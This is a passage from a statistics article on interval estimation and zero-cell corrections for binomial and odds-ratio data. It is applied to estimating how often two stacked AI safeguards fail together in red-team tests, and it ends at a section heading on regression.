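Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, reached a similar conclusion but criticized both extremes more strongly. They called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advised against it unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. Their examples also show that the textbook interval can perform poorly even with a large sample. With a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage is 94.5% at 591 trials but only 79.2% at 592. Coverage drops because, at 592 trials, a test with exactly one failure gives an interval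 that ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of tests have exactly one failure.

Several statisticians whose comments appeared with the paper objected to giving up the guarantee. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disagreed that covering too often is as bad as covering too rarely. They also pointed to another exact interval besides Clopper-Pearson, which Blyth, Still and Casella developed in the 1980s. It never covers less than 95% either, and it is shorter because it does not require 2.5% in each tail. For 25 trials, Corcoran and Mehta found it shorter on average than the Wilson interval whenever the true rate was below 10% or above 90%.

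For rare failures, this last finding strongly counters the criticism that exact intervals are wasteful, since the coverage guarantee then adds no length. Practitioners seem to prefer the guarantee anyway. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that they use exact intervals widely, although methodologists often consider these intervals too conservative.

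### What happens when failures are rare

The averages in the table give equal weight to every failure rate from 0 to 100%. Safeguards that rarely fail together have joint failure rates in a tiny part of that range, where Wilson's interval is least reliable. Agresti and Coull found that its coverage falls to 83.8% for 100 trials and a true rate of 0.2%. Brown and colleagues showed that this dip persists as the sample size n grows, but moves towards zero because it occurs at a true rate of about 0.1765/n.

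The running example is next to this dip. With 2,000 trials and two independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, the expected number of joint failures is 0.2 and the Wilson interval's coverage is 98%. If each safeguard failed 0.9% of the time instead, the expected number would be 0.16 and the coverage would be 85% (calculated).

The dip is less alarming than it looks because the error overstates the risk. Agresti and Coull trace it to the interval's lower limit after a single failure, which is too high. If the true expected number of joint failures is 0.16 and one occurs, the interval starts at 0.1765 and lies entirely above the true value. Overstating the risk does no harm to a safety claim, but it could lead someone to conclude wrongly that two safeguards share a weakness.

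Average coverage also holds up fairly well in this region. If the expected number of joint failures is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a two-sided Wilson interval covers it 94.4% of the time and a Clopper-Pearson interval 99.0% (calculated). The argument for aiming at average coverage therefore still holds for two-sided estimates when events are rare.

Wilson's one-sided 95% upper limit can be too low when failures are rare. After no failures in 20 trials, the limit is 11.9%. If the true conditional failure rate is just above that, the probability of no failures is 0.881²⁰, or 7.9%, and every test with no failures gives a limit below the true rate. Coverage is therefore 92.1% instead of 95%. For large n, coverage is 93.3% when the true rate is just above the no-failure limit and 93.8% when it is just above the one-failure limit (all calculated).

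The cause is the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution. At a true rate of 11.9%, the expected number of failures is 2.4, and zero is 1.645 standard deviations below that. A normal distribution would have 5% of its probability below zero, but the binomial probability of zero failures is 7.9%. According to Brown and colleagues, coverage errors in a two-sided interval come mainly from the jumps between possible results, though lopsidedness is also an important cause. In a one-sided interval, lopsidedness can be the larger cause.

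One-sided mid-P limits are worse. After no failures, the 95% mid-P limit is the rate at which half the probability of that result equals 5%. The full probability is then 10%, so the limit is the same as the exact 90% limit. Agresti and Coull consider mid-P a reasonable choice when the true rate may be very close to 0, but they were discussing two-sided intervals.

A developer who makes a safety claim typically names a threshold, such as a joint failure rate of 0.1%, and plans just enough trials for a test with no joint failures to support it. The error that matters is passing a pair whose true rate is at the threshold. With Wilson's one-sided upper limit, 2,703 trials without a joint failure are enough, but a pair with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 6.7% of the time. The exact limit requires 2,995 trials and keeps this chance at 5%. Wilson's limit does cover the true rate more than 95% of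 the time when averaged over all rates, because it always covers rates below the lowest limit it can give, but this average does not measure the chance of error at the developer's threshold.

After a test with no joint failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the smallest that any method with guaranteed 95% coverage can give. If a method gave a smaller limit, some true rate above that limit would produce such tests more than 5% of the time, so the method would miss that rate too often. The objection that exact intervals are wider than necessary therefore does not apply here.

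### Intervals for the odds ratio

An interval for the odds ratio is harder to construct than one for the joint failure rate. The same odds ratio can occur with many different pairs of separate failure rates, and each pair gives the counts a different distribution.

The exact conditional interval removes this problem by treating the row and column totals as fixed. Given that the first safeguard failed 20 times in 2,000 trials and the second also failed 20 times, only the number of joint failures can vary, and its distribution depends on the odds ratio ψ alone:

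probability of a joint failures = C(20, a) × C(1980, 20 − a) × ψᵃ / S

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m, and S is the sum of the same expression over all possible values of a, so the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noncentral hypergeometric distribution. With ψ = 1 it becomes the ordinary hypergeometric distribution used in Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for two-by-two tables.

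The limits are then calculated in the same way as for a single proportion. The probability of no joint failure is 82% when the odds ratio is 1, 16% when it is 10, and 2.5% when it is 21.6. The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio therefore runs from 0 to about 22.

For rare events, an evaluator can almost work out a simpler version by hand. Cunen and Hjort (2026) developed it to combine medical studies of rare side effects, in *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs*. They model the counts as Poisson variables and treat only the total number of events as fixed. In the example, the second safeguard failed 20 times, and the number of those failures that fell among the 20 trials on which the first had failed, rather than the other 1,980, follows a binomial distribution. After no joint failures, the exact upper limit of 16.8% for 0 out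 of 20 converts to a ratio of failure rates of (0.168/0.832) × (1,980/20), or about 20. This is slightly below 22 because it is a ratio of rates, not of odds.

The mid-P version of the conditional interval again counts half the probability of the observed table. Cunen and Hjort's method includes this half-correction, so its limit for the example would be about 16.

The score interval applies Wilson's idea to the odds ratio. For each candidate odds ratio, the evaluator finds the table with that odds ratio and the same row and column totals as the data, then uses it to calculate the expected number of joint failures and its standard deviation. The interval contains every odds ratio for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count.

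Most statistical software reports the logit interval, which comes from Woolf's formula. When there are no joint failures, the term 1/a in that formula is infinite and the interval does not exist. Many programs then add a constant to the counts, which causes other problems.

The next table applies all four methods to the example, and also to the same test with one joint failure (calculated):

| Method | Counts 0, 20, 20, 1,960: two-sided | Same counts: one-sided upper limit | Counts 1, 19, 19, 1,961: two-sided |
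|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 0 to 21.6 | 17.0 | 0.12 to 38 |
| Mid-P | 0 to 17.0 | 12.6 | 0.25 to 32 |
| Score | 0 to 19.2 | 13.4 | 0.89 to 34 |
| Logit | does not exist | does not exist | 0.69 to 43 |

All of these intervals are very wide, and none excludes either independence or an odds ratio of 12, the value for a tenfold excess of joint failures. The choice of method matters much less than the lack of joint failures. The methods differ most in their lower limits after one joint failure. The score interval's lower limit is 0.89, which is close to excluding independence (an odds ratio of 1), although independent safeguards would produce at least one joint failure in 18% of such tests.

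### How well the odds-ratio intervals cover

Most published coverage figures for odds ratios are for comparisons of two groups in which the event is fairly common. Zielińska-Kolasińska and Zieliński (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Odds Ratio*, calculated the coverage of the logit interval for groups of 60 and 70 and found it below the stated 95%. The exact conditional interval never covers less than its stated level, so their claim that the other intervals in the literature share this defect is too broad.

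They propose a replacement with guaranteed coverage, but it would work poorly for rare failures. They remove the unknown failure rate by averaging over all its values from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so the guarantee holds only on average over those values. The only data their interval uses are the group sizes and the estimated odds ratio. After a test with no joint failures, the estimate is 0, and the interval would be the same whether the second safeguard had failed once or 500 times on the other trials. The upper limit of the exact conditional interval does depend on that number. In the example, it is 22 with 20 failures of the second safeguard, and it would be about 3,900 with only one.

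Calculating coverage directly is more informative for rare failures. In tests of 2,000 trials where each safeguard fails 20 times and the true odds ratio is 12, the exact interval contains the true ratio in 99% of tests, the mid-P and score intervals in 96%, and the logit interval in 86%, counting tests in which the logit interval does not exist as misses. If the safeguards are instead independent, the logit interval does not exist in 82% of tests.

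The mid-P and score intervals are also less reliable at some odds ratios. Their coverage drops to about 92% just above the upper limits they give for a test with no joint failures, which are 17 for mid-P and 19 for score. Their one-sided limits are even less reliable. If the true odds ratio is just above the one-sided score limit of 13.4, about 9% of tests have no joint failures and give a limit that is too low. The corresponding figure for mid-P is 10%.

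### Advice for evaluations of language models

Developers of AI evaluations have recently taken up the same debate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the textbook interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. In one of their examples, a benchmark of 20 questions on tool use, the textbook interval has zero width for some models and extends below 0% or above 100% for others.

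Their main simulation drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of answers for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated in 1998. For a single success rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which combines the data with a prior assumption about which rates are plausible. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too conservative.

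Bowyer and colleagues use the odds ratio to compare the success rates of two models. The arithmetic is much the same for comparing the second safeguard's failure rate when the first has failed with its failure rate when the first has held. They confirm that the interval based on Fisher's exact test guarantees its coverage, but find it very conservative in small samples and recommend a Bayesian interval instead.

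This advice suits reports of a model's accuracy, where errors in either direction are equally unwelcome, but not claims that two safeguards rarely fail together. It is based on success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which provide little evidence about joint failure rates far below 1%. It is also based on two-sided intervals, whereas a safety claim depends only on the upper limit. An evaluator who followed the advice after 100 attacks without a failure would report a one-sided Wilson limit of 2.6%, when the exact limit is 3.0%.

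### Which interval to use, and what it costs

For a one-sided safety bound, the exact interval is the better choice because its guarantee covers the error that the claim must avoid, and it requires little extra testing. If a test finds no joint failures, the exact method needs about 3.00/limit trials to support a given limit on the joint failure rate, and the Wilson method needs about 2.71/limit, a difference of 11%. For a limit of 0.01%, the exact method needs 29,956 trials and the Wilson method 27,053. For a limit of 10% on the conditional failure rate, the exact method needs 29 failures of the first safeguard and the Wilson method 25. If each failure takes 100 trials to find, the four extra failures add about 400 trials.

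Guaranteeing coverage takes more extra trials for the odds ratio than for the joint failure rate. In the example, the one-sided exact limit is 17.0 and the score limit is 13.4. Lowering the exact limit to 13.4 would take about 2,500 trials without a joint failure instead of 2,000, if each safeguard still failed 1% of the time. The score limit needs fewer trials partly because it misses the true odds ratio more often than its stated error rate.

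For a two-sided estimate, where understating the dependence is no worse than overstating it, the Wilson interval is a sensible default for the joint failure rate, and the mid-P interval is a sensible default for the odds ratio. The evaluator should not read much into a Wilson or score interval whose lower limit depends on a single joint failure.

Using the Wilson interval instead of the exact one saves a moderate number of trials. With eight joint failures in 82,000 trials, the exact interval for the joint failure rate runs from 0.0042% to 0.0192% and the Wilson interval from 0.0049% to 0.0193%. The upper limits are almost the same, so the exact interval is wider mainly because its lower limit is lower. The evaluator would need about ten joint failures instead of eight, or roughly 20,000 more trials, for the ratio of the exact interval's upper limit to its lower limit to match Wilson's.

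## What to report when no trial defeats both safeguards

With a good interval, the evaluator still has to choose an estimate to report when there are no joint failures. In the running example, each safeguard failed on 20 of 2,000 trials, but they never failed together, so the counts are 0, 20, 20 and 1,960.

Some statisticians would report only an upper limit, because a test with no joint failures can't support anything more. Others add a small constant to every cell of the two-by-two table, which makes the odds ratio finite and, at moderate counts, nearly unbiased. Analysts who use regression models often penalise the likelihood instead, which has the same effect in a two-by-two table but also works when the model includes attack type and other variables. Bayesians combine the counts with a prior distribution, arguing that an evaluator always knows something about the safeguards before testing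 them.

### Reporting only an upper limit

An upper limit can be a useful result, and calculating it adds nothing to the data. For example, the exact limit of 13.9% on the second safeguard's conditional failure rate means the pair lets through less than a seventh of what the first safeguard lets through alone.

People want a point estimate mostly because an upper limit is a poor substitute for one in later calculations. Every pair of safeguards with no joint failures in 2,000 trials gets the same limit on its joint failure rate, so a developer can't use the limit to choose between pairs. Adding up the limits for many kinds of attack also exaggerates the total risk, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at their upper limits.

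### Where one half comes from

The usual constant is one half. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Frank Yates, who used a half in 1934 to improve a significance test. The argument for adding it to the cells of an odds ratio is different. In the mid-1950s, Haldane and Francis Anscombe separately showed that it removes most of the bias in the log of a ratio of counts.

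The bias arises because the logarithm is a curved function. A count that is too low by some amount reduces the logarithm more than a count that is too high by the same amount raises it, so the average of the logarithm is below the logarithm of the average. For a rare-event count X with expected value m, adding a constant k gives

average of ln(X + k) ≈ ln m + (k − ½)/m

The k/m term comes from the added constant, and the −1/(2m) term comes from the curvature. The two terms cancel when k is one half. John Gart later applied the same correction to the variance by adding one half to each count in Woolf's formula.

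In *A Nonparametric Measure of Local Association for two-way Contingency Tables*, Hui and Geenens (2012) derive a similar cancellation for odds ratios that vary with a continuous quantity such as a patient's age. They also cite a 1991 comparison by Walter and Cook in which the half-corrected log odds ratio performed well on bias and mean squared error.

The approximation requires m to be reasonably large. If the true expected count is 2, the average logarithm after adding a half corresponds to a count of 2.05, about 3% too high. If the true expected count is 0.2, as for two independent safeguards in the example, the average logarithm corresponds to a count of 0.62, three times too high (calculated). The correction therefore fails to remove the bias in the tables where evaluators need it most.

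### What the half does to this table

Adding a half to each cell gives counts of 0.5, 20.5, 20.5 and 1,960.5. The odds ratio is then 0.5 × 1,960.5/20.5², or 2.3, and Woolf's formula gives a 95% interval from 0.14 to 40 (calculated). This estimate suggests that the safeguards fail together more than twice as often as chance would predict, even though they never failed together in the test.

This happens because independence predicts only 0.2 joint failures, and the correction adds 0.5. When there are no joint failures, the corrected odds ratio is roughly the added constant divided by the expected number of joint failures, so it depends on the constant the evaluator chooses and the length of the test. If each safeguard fails on 1% of trials and they never fail together, the corrected odds ratio is 8.1 after 500 trials, 2.3 after 2,000, 0.96 after 5,000 and 0.24 after 20,000 (calculated), so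 shorter tests appear to show more dependence.

The corrected interval for this table, 0.14 to 40, easily includes independence, so it won't mislead anyone who reads it. But following Haldane's argument means adding the half to every table, including those with no empty cell. If the test had produced one joint failure, the corrected interval would run from 1.4 to 43 and exclude independence. Independent safeguards produce at least one joint failure in 18% of such tests, so the false alarm rate would be 18% instead of 5% (calculated). Much software adds the half only when a cell is empty, which avoids these false alarms but departs from Haldane's argument.

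Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Nakagawa and colleagues estimate bias by fitting a simple model to the data, drawing many artificial data sets from it and comparing the average estimate from those data sets with the original estimate. In the basic version for odds ratios, a safeguard pair with no joint failures has a fitted conditional failure rate of zero, so the joint-failure count, which is the one that matters, is zero in every artificial data set.

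### Lessons from combining medical studies

Medical statisticians have long experience with this correction because they often combine many small studies of rare side effects in meta-analyses. Cochrane Skin, part of a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, quotes guidance from the network's handbook that the fixed correction biases studies "towards no difference" and overstates their variance. In Cochrane Skin's example, none of 8 patients in one group and 5 of 13 in the other had the outcome, and the correction raises the odds ratio from 0 to 0.09 (calculated).

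When failures are rare, adding 0.5 to the counts in both groups can move the estimate past "no difference" and reverse its direction. The two groups in a safeguard test are the trials on which the first safeguard failed and those on which it held, here 20 and 1,980. The addition has a far larger effect on the smaller group.

One remedy is to make the added constant proportional to group size. StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options*, a guide to a statistics program, gives a formula of this kind in which the two groups' constants add up to 1. In the example, the constants are 0.01 for the 20 trials and 0.99 for the other 1,980, and the odds ratio falls from 2.3 to about 0.05. The upper limit of its interval from Woolf's formula is about 15 million (calculated). *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* favors this type of correction over the half,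 particularly for unequal groups, but describes it as adding one divided by the size of the opposite group. Taken literally, that gives an odds ratio of 0.0025. In an overview of methods for rare events, Efthimiou (2019) reports that size-based corrections perform better than the half but that critics object to the arbitrary choice of constant.

These choices affect published results. *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* reanalysed existing reviews and found that the fixed correction changed the odds ratio by a factor of more than 1.25, in either direction, in about 30% of the meta-analyses. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* says a correction "could swamp the data". Cunen and Hjort advise against half corrections for the same reason, and their own method adds nothing to the counts.

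Adding a half to each cell is most misleading when an evaluator splits a test into batches. Suppose the 2,000 trials cover 20 attack types with 100 trials each, and each safeguard fails once per batch, on different trials. The total counts are still 0, 20, 20 and 1,960. But with a half added to each cell, every batch has an odds ratio of 22, and the standard inverse-variance weighted average of the log odds ratios gives a combined 95% interval from 10 to 49. The exact conditional interval for the same batches runs from 0 to 20 (both calculated). The correction adds half a joint failure to each batch, or ten in total, which is enough to produce a statistically significant result even though no joint failure occurred.

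### Whether studies with no events count

Medical statisticians also disagree about studies in which neither group had any events. *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) traces the dispute to a 2007 analysis of the diabetes drug Avandia. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 48 studies to test whether the drug increased heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. Nobody died of cardiovascular disease in 25 of the studies, and Nissen and Wolski's method in effect discarded those 25 when estimating the drug's effect on such deaths. Other researchers soon challenged this exclusion.

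Those who exclude studies without events argue that these studies can't show which group has the higher risk, because once the total number of events is fixed at zero, each group must have zero events whatever the odds ratio. Those who include them reply that fixing the total discards information. Chen and colleagues agree, citing earlier work that found methods using the full likelihood have more power, and they construct an exact interval that includes these studies. The article on phase II trials adds an ethical argument that data from patients who consented to take part should be used.

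Including or excluding trials with no events can change a medical conclusion. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* describes an extreme case in which heparin's effect on preventing non-fatal pulmonary embolism was statistically significant without the no-event trials but not with them.

For safeguards, the corresponding case is a batch of attacks on which one safeguard never failed. The argument for excluding this batch when estimating the odds ratio seems sound if that safeguard's failure rate in the batch could be anything, because a rate close enough to zero would make zero failures nearly certain at any odds ratio. The batch becomes informative if the evaluator assumes that its failure rate is similar to those in other batches. Estimates of the joint failure rate should clearly include the batch, because a thousand trials without a failure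 of one safeguard are also a thousand trials without a joint failure, and leaving them out would overstate the risk.

### Firth's penalised likelihood

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same problem. It normally uses maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. With no joint failures, the likelihood keeps rising as the log odds ratio falls towards minus infinity, so the log odds ratio has no finite estimate. Statisticians call this separation, and *Bring More Data!* describes a two-by-two table with one empty cell as the simplest case.

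Software doesn't always detect an infinite estimate. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a model of team strength to 262 basketball games, including 17 that the Philadelphia 76ers played and lost. The program estimated the 76ers' strength as −19 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. A standard test on those figures gives no evidence that the 76ers were weaker, although the Spurs had won 13 of 17 games.

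David Firth's solution, from 1993, is to add a penalty to the log-likelihood equal to half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. For a two-by-two table, let q₁ be the second safeguard's failure rate when the first has failed and q₂ its failure rate when the first has held. Apart from a constant, the penalty is then

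½ ln q₁ + ½ ln(1 − q₁) + ½ ln q₂ + ½ ln(1 − q₂)

A real trial on which both safeguards fail adds ln q₁ to the log-likelihood, so the penalty is equivalent to adding half a trial to each of the four cells. Firth's method therefore gives the same odds ratio as adding a half, 2.3. Unlike adding a half, it also works in models with many variables, where there is no single table to correct. Kosmidis and Firth proved that its estimates are always finite, provided that no variable duplicates the others.

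They also proved that the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half, which matters when events are rare. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, measured the effect in simulations with ten explanatory variables. Firth's method overstated the average event rate by up to 19.4%, although its estimates of the variables' effects were nearly unbiased. That low bias may not carry over to safeguards. Every simulated scenario had an expected total of more than 20 events, and Puhr and colleagues left out the few data sets with separation, which the example has by definition.

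Puhr and colleagues propose two repairs. The first re-estimates only the baseline rate, so that the average predicted rate matches the observed rate. In the example, this leaves the odds ratio at 2.3. The second treats the added half-trials as a separate group with its own baseline, which gives an odds ratio of 0.47 in the example (calculated). Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer the second because its predictions are more accurate. The choice of repair therefore determines whether the example's estimate shows the safeguards failing together more or less often than chance.

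### A prior on the four outcomes

The usual prior for four probabilities that add up to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one parameter per outcome, which acts like a number of earlier trials with that outcome. After the test, the posterior mean of an outcome's probability is its parameter plus its count, divided by the sum of all parameters and counts.

Setting all four parameters to 1 gives a uniform prior, which looks neutral because it treats every combination of the four probabilities as equally likely. The example's counts then become 1, 21, 21 and 1,961. The estimated joint failure rate is 1/2,004 and each separate rate is 22/2,004, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 4.1 even though the data contain no joint failures (calculated).

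When failures are rare, this prior strongly favours positive dependence. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time, the joint failure rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and the uniform prior treats every value in that range as equally likely. Independence would give a joint rate of 0.01%, near the bottom of the range. The prior therefore implies a 99% chance of positive dependence and an even chance that the joint rate is at least 50 times what independence would give. The 2,000 trials lower the chance of positive dependence only to about 80% (calculated), because they are too few to outweigh the prior.

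With a Dirichlet prior, the estimated joint failure rate depends only on the number of joint failures and the total number of trials. The estimate would be 1/2,004 whether each safeguard had failed 20 times or 500 times, although most evaluators would consider a pair that had failed 500 times each more dangerous.

An evaluator who prefers to start from independence can instead distribute the imaginary trials as independence predicts from the observed failure rates. Four imaginary trials then add 0.0004 to the joint cell instead of 1. When there are no joint failures, the observed-to-expected ratio is A/(n + A), where A is the number of imaginary trials and n the number of real ones. The ratio is 0.002 with A = 4, which suggests that the safeguards almost never fail together, and 0.5 with A = 2,000. Stephen Fienberg and Paul Holland proposed a formula in 1973 for choosing A from the data.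 For these counts it gives an A of about 985,000 and a ratio of 0.998, or almost exact independence (calculated).

### The choice of correction supplies the estimate

The next table shows how much the answer for the same 2,000 trials depends on the method (calculated):

| Method | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0 |
| Four imaginary trials distributed as independence predicts | 0.002 |
| Constants proportional to group size, adding up to 1 | 0.05 |
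| Firth's method with the half-trials as a separate group | 0.47 |
| One tenth added to each cell | 0.49 |
| One half added to each cell, or Firth's original method | 2.3 |
| Uniform prior | 4.4 |

The nonzero estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000, though each comes from a defensible method. All of them are compatible with the data, since the exact interval for these counts runs from 0 to about 22. An assumption equivalent to less than one trial in the joint cell can move the estimate this much, so an odds ratio of 2.3 or 0.05 mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of software and should not be reported as a finding. Evaluators should report the counts and the upper limit first, and give any corrected estimate with the constant that produced it and the result under at least one other constant.

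### Priors built from earlier systems

Critics of Bayesian methods see this sensitivity as a reason to avoid priors. Chen and colleagues quote the view that for rare events Bayesian analyses "may raise more questions than they settle". Those who use priors reply that the table is a reason to avoid arbitrary priors, but not informative ones. Adding a half is itself a prior, chosen for mathematical convenience. If earlier pairs of safeguards shared 5% of their failures, analysts who ignore that evidence about the next pair are also making a choice.

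Around 2000, the software engineers Bev Littlewood, Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini tried this approach on systems very similar to stacked safeguards. They studied protection systems, such as those that shut down an industrial plant, with two separately developed software channels, where an accident requires both channels to fail on the same demand. They put a prior on the probabilities of the four outcomes and updated it with test results. Updating was straightforward in principle, but choosing the prior was difficult. An expert may know roughly how often each channel fails but have little idea how often both fail together, and a mathematically convenient prior can imply beliefs the expert doesn't hold. This difficulty is one reason for the later interest in conservative bounds on joint failure.

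Nuclear risk analysts have more data. A plant's backup pumps, valves and generators can fail together because of a shared cause, such as a maintenance error. Analysts describe this with common-cause parameters. The simplest, the beta factor, is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In the alpha-factor model, the parameters are the shares of failure events that involve one component, two components and so on. For two safeguards, the share involving both is a/(a + b + c), or 0 out of 40 in the example. Single plants see very few such events, so analysts pool reports from many plants, judge how plausible each event would be at the plant being studied, and use the result as a Dirichlet prior.

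An evaluator could do the same with red-team records. Suppose that in earlier tests of similar pairs, at least one safeguard failed on 100 trials, and both failed on 5 of those. Adding the new result gives 5 joint failures in 140 such trials, or 3.6%. At the example's failure rates, the observed-to-expected ratio is then about 6.7, compared with about 9 from the earlier records alone. If the evaluator doubts that the old pairs resemble the new one and gives their records a tenth of the weight, the ratio falls to 2.0 (all calculated).

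The answer still depends heavily on the prior, but people who disagree about the prior can now check how similar the old safeguards and attacks were to the new ones. The old safeguards should at least have failed about as often as the new ones. If two independent safeguards each fail in 20% of trials, both fail in 11% of the trials where at least one does, compared with 0.5% if each fails in 1% of trials (both calculated). Records from weak safeguards would therefore make a strong pair look dependent even if it was not.

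## The case for choosing trials in which failures are common

Some statisticians prefer to change the test so that joint failures occur, rather than apply corrections or priors to a table with an empty cell. When two independent safeguards each fail on 1% of inputs, both hold on about 98% of ordinary trials, and those trials provide almost no information about dependence. Running trials where failures are more common produces more joint failures for the same budget.

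Two of these designs assume only random sampling. In one, the evaluator uses the first safeguard's result to choose which trials go to the second. In the other, the evaluator runs the second safeguard only on the first one's failures. Regression, importance sampling and stress tests go further, but each adds an assumption that the evaluator may be unable to check from the test.

### Choosing trials by the first safeguard's result

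Suppose the first safeguard is a cheap classifier and the second is expensive, such as a human reviewer. The evaluator runs the classifier on every prompt, then keeps all the prompts that got past it and a random fraction f of those it blocked. The reviewer sees only these prompts. In the notation of the two-by-two table, the expected counts change from a, b, c and d to a, b, fc and fd. The odds ratio becomes (a × fd)/(b × fc), which still equals ad/(bc) because f cancels.

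Epidemiologists have relied on this cancellation for decades. In a case-control study, they recruit people who have a disease and a sample of people who don't, then compare their past exposures, such as smoking. Jerome Cornfield showed in 1951 that the odds ratio from such a study estimates how much an exposure multiplies the risk of a rare disease. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, extended the result to logistic regression. They proved that researchers can analyse the selected sample as if they had followed a whole population forward in time, and still get valid odds ratios and large-sample variances.

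For a worked example, take 80,000 prompts and two independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. The cheap one lets through 800 prompts. The evaluator runs the costly one on those 800 and on 3,200 of the rest (calculated):

| Expected result | Both safeguards on all 80,000 | Costly safeguard on 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 8 | 8 |
| Only the cheap one fails | 792 | 792 |
| Only the costly one fails | 792 | 32 |
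| Both hold | 78,408 | 3,168 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1 |
| 95% interval extends by a factor of | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The interval is only slightly wider, although the evaluator has run the costly safeguard one-twentieth as often. Both designs include all eight joint failures, which account for most of the variance.

Most other measures do change, because the selected sample has far too many failures of the first safeguard. If the same two safeguards failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, the measures would be (calculated):

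| Measure | All 80,000 trials | Selected 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Second safeguard's conditional failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Joint failure rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 10 | 3.7 |

An evaluator who knows the sampling fraction can correct the distortion. Each of the 3,200 prompts represents 24.75 blocked prompts, so multiplying their counts by 24.75 restores the original table. The joint failure rate doesn't need this correction. Joint failures can occur only on prompts where the first safeguard failed, and the evaluator ran the second safeguard on all of those, so the estimate is the number of joint failures divided by 80,000, as in the full test.

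The number of blocked prompts to include depends on cost. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) advise political scientists who study wars to collect every available event and, as a rough rule, no more than two to five times as many non-events, because each extra non-event adds less information once non-events outnumber events. In the independent example, adding 800 blocked prompts to the 800 failures gives an interval that extends by a factor of 2.7. The factor is 2.2 with 3,200 blocked prompts and 2.1 with 8,000 (calculated).

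The rule works less well for a strongly dependent pair. With a tenfold excess, the evaluator would expect 80 joint failures but only 29 failures of the costly safeguard among the 3,200 blocked prompts, which makes 29 the smallest count. The interval extends by a factor of 1.5 on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.3 for the full test (calculated). King and Zeng also suggest a sequential version that suits this case better, in which the evaluator starts with equal numbers of events and non-events, then adds non-events until the interval is narrow enough.

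An evaluator who selects trials by outcome must still produce 80,000 harmful prompts and run the classifier on all of them to find the first safeguard's failures. If producing a prompt costs as much as one run of the costly safeguard, and the classifier is free, selection cuts the total cost by a little under half (calculated). The design is most valuable when prompts are cheap and the second safeguard is slow or requires human labor. If each safeguard failed on only 0.1% of inputs, the evaluator would need to screen 8 million prompts but run the costly safeguard only about 40,000 times (calculated).

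Both groups of prompts also have to come from the same source. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country, because the patients differ in how readily they seek medical care. A red team could easily make the same mistake by taking the classifier's failures from a public collection of jailbreaks and its successes from ordinary traffic. The jailbreaks would probably be harder for the second safeguard too, and the odds ratio would then reflect the difference between the two sources.

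### Running the second safeguard only on the first one's failures

An evaluator who mainly wants to know how much the second safeguard adds can leave out the blocked prompts altogether. What remains is a single proportion, the second safeguard's conditional failure rate. As calculated earlier, 29 failures of the first safeguard with no joint failure put this rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A plan that tolerates a joint failure or two needs more (calculated):

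| Upper limit on the conditional failure rate | No joint failure allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The evaluator has to choose the column before the test. A plan with 29 failures that allows no joint failures needs little data but is fairly strict. A pair whose true conditional failure rate is 1% passes 75% of the time, and a pair with a rate of 5% passes 23% of the time (calculated).

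These numbers don't depend on the first safeguard's failure rate, which affects only how many prompts must be screened to collect its failures. Collecting 29 failures takes about 2,900 screened prompts at a 1% failure rate and about 29,000 at 0.1%.

A limit of 10% shows that the second safeguard adds a lot of protection, but it is weak evidence of independence. If the second safeguard fails on 1% of all inputs, the limit still allows joint failures to occur ten times as often as independence would predict. To judge dependence, the evaluator also needs the second safeguard's separate failure rate, perhaps from earlier tests on similar prompts. If that rate is known to be 1%, the evaluator can run the earlier 100,000-trial test for an observed-to-expected ratio below 2 by trying the second safeguard only on the first one's failures, of which there would be about 1,000. The pair still passes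 with 12 or fewer joint failures.

A deployed stack often collects these data anyway. If the second safeguard receives only what the first lets through, its logs contain the counts a and b but not c and d. Those two counts are enough to estimate the conditional failure rate, provided someone can later identify which inputs were harmful.

### Regression and the information in rare events

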